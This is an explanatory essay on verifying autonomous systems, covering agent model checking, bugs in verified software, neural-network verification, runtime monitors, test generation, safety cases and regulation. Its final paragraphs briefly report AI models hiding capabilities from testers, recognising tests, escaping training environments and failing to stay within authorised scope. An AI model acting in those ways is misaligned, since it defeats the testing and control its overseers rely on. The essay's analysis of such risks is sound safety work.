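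Their tool checks the agent's program itself, not a separate model of it. Where the program needs information from a sensor, the tool explores every possible answer. In one example, a rescue robot searches a collapsed building. The researchers proved that, whatever the sensors report, the robot believes it can leave only if it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave a survivor behind, because its sensors can fail to detect someone under the rubble.

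Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that nobody can have a precise model of the real world, so they verify that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to something bad. They compare this with how people judge a human pilot, who acts safely by using the available information competently. Safety analyses of aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to be safe, but an engineer can check whether an agent of this kind will.

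A failed proof attempt can also reveal faults. Researchers tried to prove that a satellite would always return to its path after a broken fuel line pushed it off course. They found that if an order to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, the satellite could try to go to two places at once. To find this fault by testing, a tester would have had to think of sending the order during the recovery.

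Luckcuck also recommends that developers use symbolic components, made of explicit rules and plans, for the important decisions and confine neural networks to jobs such as recognising objects, so that they can prove more about the system. He points out that engineers can check the design against a formal requirement first and later monitor the running system against the same requirement. Both papers are by advocates and rely on chosen examples, but the argument is strong for systems built this way. It doesn't help much with an agent whose decisions come from a language model.

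*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets the more ambitious goal of giving AI systems in general a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation instead of a promise that none can occur. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify only the agent's choices, while this approach also covers the consequences of those choices.

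### Faults in verified software

Testers have examined some programs that came with proofs, and their results show quite precisely where the remaining faults lie.

CompCert is a C compiler, and most of its translation steps have been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared how the resulting programs behaved. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, but they found only a few in CompCert. In one case, a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover produced wrong code. In another, CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit because the developers expected the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers, which it did.

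In the parts of CompCert that the proof covered, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in the corresponding parts of every other compiler they tested. They used about six years of processor time trying to make a newer version produce wrong code and failed. These test results are impressive evidence for proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three verified systems for coordinating several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results.

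| Where the fault was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The proofs held, but they depended on assumptions about everything around them, and some of those assumptions were false. For the delivery robot, a proof about the door would rely on the door sensor. If a loose cable makes the sensor always report "closed", the robot will drive with its door open even though the proof is still valid for the model. Someone testing a verified system should therefore concentrate on the sensors, drivers and other connections.

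The requirement can also be wrong. Under the rules of the air, two aircraft approaching head-on with a danger of collision must each turn right. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated this rule into a formula about the agent's beliefs: if the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes that it is heading right. The formula omits the danger of collision, so someone has to make sure that the sensor unit alerts the agent only when that danger exists.

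### Can anyone model the open world?

The dispute over proof for AI is mainly about the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals that would require predicting what a given piece of DNA does, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

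Supporters have two replies. One is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at writing proofs, which could greatly reduce the work of verification. This seems likely, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because the proofs could still be about a wrong model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the better reply, which is that a model of the world needs only the detail relevant to the requirement. Where details are uncertain, the model can allow for more possibilities than actually exist. For example, if the delivery robot's model allows a car to approach at any speed up to 30 metres per second, its designers don't have to predict any driver's behaviour. But to be sure of an eight-second gap, the robot then has to see 240 metres of empty road, so it will never cross a street where it can see only 100 metres. If the designers assume that nobody drives faster than 50 km/h, about 111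 metres is enough for a car at steady speed, but the guarantee no longer applies if someone drives faster.

A model with cautious assumptions can thus preserve the guarantee while making the system less useful, which is acceptable for some tasks. But those assumptions can cover only possibilities that somebody has thought to include. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from an IEEE working group, calls it inherently impossible to model unknown aspects of the environment. Proof therefore seems realistic for a claim such as "this program can't open a network connection", where engineers built most of the relevant environment themselves. For a claim such as "this agent will not harm its users", nobody has a model that would make a proof very useful.

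### What a proof can say about a neural network

A neural network is itself a mathematical object, so nobody needs to model it from scratch. The usual approach is to prove something about all the inputs near a given one. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, which computes

a = max(0, x + y), b = max(0, x − y), output = a − b

and reports a pedestrian if the output is positive. Suppose x can be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2 and y anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Then a is between 1.4 and 1.8, and b is between 0.4 and 0.8. The output must be at least 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the network reports a pedestrian for all of these infinitely many inputs.

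If x ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 and y from 0.2 to 0.8, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, which proves nothing. The true minimum is 0.4. The calculated limit is lower because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, and these can't occur together. A verifier can split the range into smaller pieces and try again, but a large network may need too many pieces to check.

Tools compete on problems like this every year in VNN-COMP, the neural-network verification competition. The 2025 competition included small controllers and image classifiers, all far smaller than the language models behind current software agents. Besides size, the lack of a precise specification limits what these tools can prove. A tool might prove that a detector still recognises the child in one photograph after any slight change in brightness, but it can't prove that the detector recognises children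 in general, because nobody has written down which of all possible images show a child.

### Monitoring the run in progress

Runtime monitoring doesn't require predicting the world, and it can also check the assumptions behind a proof. Luckcuck describes a self-driving vehicle whose designers used a model checker to show that it always keeps a safe distance, given certain assumptions about the traffic. On the road, a monitor checks those assumptions and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the traffic violates them.

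A monitor checks only the current run, so a year without an alarm doesn't prove that the system will behave correctly the next day. The alarm may also come too late, and someone still has to decide how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects a vehicle's brakes getting weaker. The vehicle could then brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether, but the monitor alone doesn't determine which it should do. They regard finding and verifying the right fallback as difficult. For the delivery robot, stopping is usually safe on the pavement but not halfway across a road.

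When a system has a safe fallback, adding a monitor can let engineers prove a smaller claim instead of relying on one that nobody could test. Suppose a learned planner steers the robot along the pavement at up to 1.5 metres per second. Testers can't try every situation in which it might drive into someone, so the developers add a separate monitor that brakes whenever anything is too close, and the planner can't override it.

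If the monitor reacts within 0.2 seconds, the robot travels 0.3 metres before it begins to brake. If it then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it stops after another second and 0.75 metres. A person walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in those 1.2 seconds. So if the monitor starts to react when the person is at least 3.45 metres away, the robot will have stopped by the time they meet, whatever the planner commands.

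The proof now depends on the reaction time, the brakes, the walking speed and the distance sensor. Engineers can measure the first two fairly easily. It is harder to show that the sensor detects every person within 3.45 metres, but this is still a much narrower claim than that the planner always behaves well. A runner would exceed the assumed walking speed. Allowing for someone running at 5 metres per second raises the distance to 7.05 metres, and the robot would then hardly move on a busy pavement.

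Luckcuck recommends pairing learned components with a "governor" of this kind. He stresses that the design must let the governor block a wrong output before it reaches the rest of the system. Writing the governor as ordinary software would only move the verification problem to the governor, so he wants its requirement written in a formal language that engineers can verify.

A monitor that sometimes fails can still make testing more practical. If the planner attempts something dangerous in 1 of 1,000 crossings and the monitor fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, an accident happens once in a million crossings. By the 3/p rule, testers can support each 1-in-1,000 figure with about 3,000 runs, whereas testing the whole robot would take about three million. But the dangerous attempts they stage to test the monitor have to resemble the ones the planner makes in use. If the planner sets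 off because the camera missed a car, a monitor that uses the same camera will probably miss the car too.

### Using models to generate tests

Formal methods can also help testers choose which tests to run. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder tested the control program of a robot that hands a person four table legs, one at a time. The robot should let go of a leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at it, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. A random sequence of human actions rarely completes the table, because the person has to give the right commands in the right order.

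*Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) models the person working with the robot as a belief-desire-intention agent. A controlling agent gives this simulated person beliefs, such as that two table legs are needed, and the beliefs trigger plans. The method records the resulting actions, removes the robot's part, and uses the rest to test the real control program in a simulator. Alternatively, a model checker can search for a way to reach a given situation, and the sequence of steps it finds becomes the test.

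In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) compared both methods with random sequences, using 160 tests for each. The BDI tests covered up to 92% of the code, and reached 86% in a second study with a home-care robot. None of the random tests included a person who asked for all four table legs and was ready to take at least one, while each of the other two methods produced 24 such tests. The table shows how many tests violated each of the table robot's requirements, except for two that the robot met whenever the tests checked them.

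| Requirement | Random | Model checker | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release it if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not release it if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers call the BDI tests the most effective at finding violations because only they exposed a violation of the third requirement. This is weak evidence because it rests on two tests out of 160. Two failures scattered at random among the 480 tests would both belong to the same method about a third of the time. The random tests were also by far the best at exposing the hand that closed too soon, so a tester would do well to use a mixture of methods. The BDI models did take less work, with the table robot's taking about 6 hours compared with 10.5 for the model checker's.

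### One task examined in three ways

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examined how often the same robot succeeds at a single handover task, using model checking, simulation and experiments with ten volunteers. The model checker calculates probabilities, so it gave a success rate.

At first the three methods disagreed. The model checker gave a success rate of almost 100%, the simulator 80% and the experiments 88%. The simulated robot often dropped the table leg, and the formal model hadn't included dropping. The real robot dropped the leg three times in 100 trials of its grip.

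The researchers then corrected the simulator based on the experiments and got 87.8%. Correcting the formal model took longer. They entered the sensors' measured error rates, but the result stayed at almost 100% because the modelled robot kept reading its sensors until they all agreed. They had measured errors per handover, so they changed the model to allow one reading per handover. In the experiments, the pressure sensor had worked in 92.9% of handovers and the location sensor in 96.9%, and multiplying these gives 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of dropping the leg reduced the result to 88.2%, and adding a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations reduced it to 88.0%.

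The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the formal model to match the same 100 handovers. With 88 successes in 100, the 95% interval for the true success rate is still about 80% to 94%, which is enough to show that the robot missed its 95% target. The disagreements were more useful, since each one exposed a mistake in a model. The crash had appeared only in simulation, where the researchers could do 500 runs.

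Another requirement was that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person isn't ready. The model checker gave this a probability of 1. But in the model, the person was always ready, and the sensors never reported a person as ready who wasn't. The volunteers in the experiments were always ready too, so the experiments didn't test the requirement. The simulations passed all 53 relevant tests, but the program that judged them relied on the sensors to determine whether the person was ready. None of the three methods examined what happens when the sensors wrongly report that someone is ready, which is when the robot might drop a table leg on the person's foot.

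Webster and colleagues compared only the success rate in detail, and say that the other requirements could be compared the same way. But three methods can agree and still rely on the same false assumption, as two simulators can.

### Deciding whether to release a system

Before releasing a system, developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. A safety case does this by dividing the claim that the system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and giving the evidence for each. Part of a safety case for the delivery robot might look like this.

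| Claim | Evidence | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With correct inputs, the crossing logic obeys the eight-second rule | Model checking and exhaustive tests of the distance function | The installed software differs from the model |
| The robot detects approaching cars | Street tests that follow the operational profile | The real streets differ from the test streets |
| The robot stops before it reaches a person on the pavement | Proof of the braking rule and measurements of the brakes | The pavement is icy, or someone is running |
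| Developers will notice failures soon after release | Monitoring of a small first fleet | Some failures leave no record |

Dividing a claim into smaller ones is often the only practical way to support it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. Testing this directly would take too long, so engineers work out how reliable the sensors, brakes and control software have to be, and verify that they are. But someone also has to show that the smaller claims together establish the large one, and Leahy and colleagues say that this needs more research. Conservative Bayesian inference can help with the calculation by combining confidence from a proof with the number of tests passed.

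Regulators can require such an argument, but they can't calculate whether it is good enough. In their 2020 framework, Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. They found that most existing standards covered autonomy barely or not at all.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around the safety case, in which developers must explain why their tests and other evidence support their claims. They must also keep checking those claims against what happens in service. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a list of tests to pass. This flexibility suits products that differ greatly from one another, but much depends on whether the assessor is willing to reject a weak argument.

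The UN's rules for vehicles put more emphasis on tests that an authority can witness. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep themselves in their lane, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with tests on a track and on public roads. The UN's broader method for assessing automated driving adds simulation, plus monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. A few track tests can show whether the documents describe the car that the manufacturer built, but they are too few to establish a low accident rate.

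In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models test them for severe risks and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Their tests should give results that hold outside the test setting, and they should take precautions against models that deceive their testers, for example by hiding what they can do. The code can't supply the methods for this, and nobody yet has a fully reliable way to test agents that recognise tests.

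In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well. This makes sense for agents that can reach outside systems, since a safety case written just before release would come too late to prevent break-ins like those of July 2026. But there is no finished model to test when training starts, so the argument has to rely on the isolation of the training environment, on monitoring, and on the behaviour of earlier models, which may have been less capable of escaping that environment.

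Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Such failures are enough to stop a release even if nobody knows how often they would occur in real use. If OpenAI retrains the model until it passes these tests, the company will need new tests to support releasing it.
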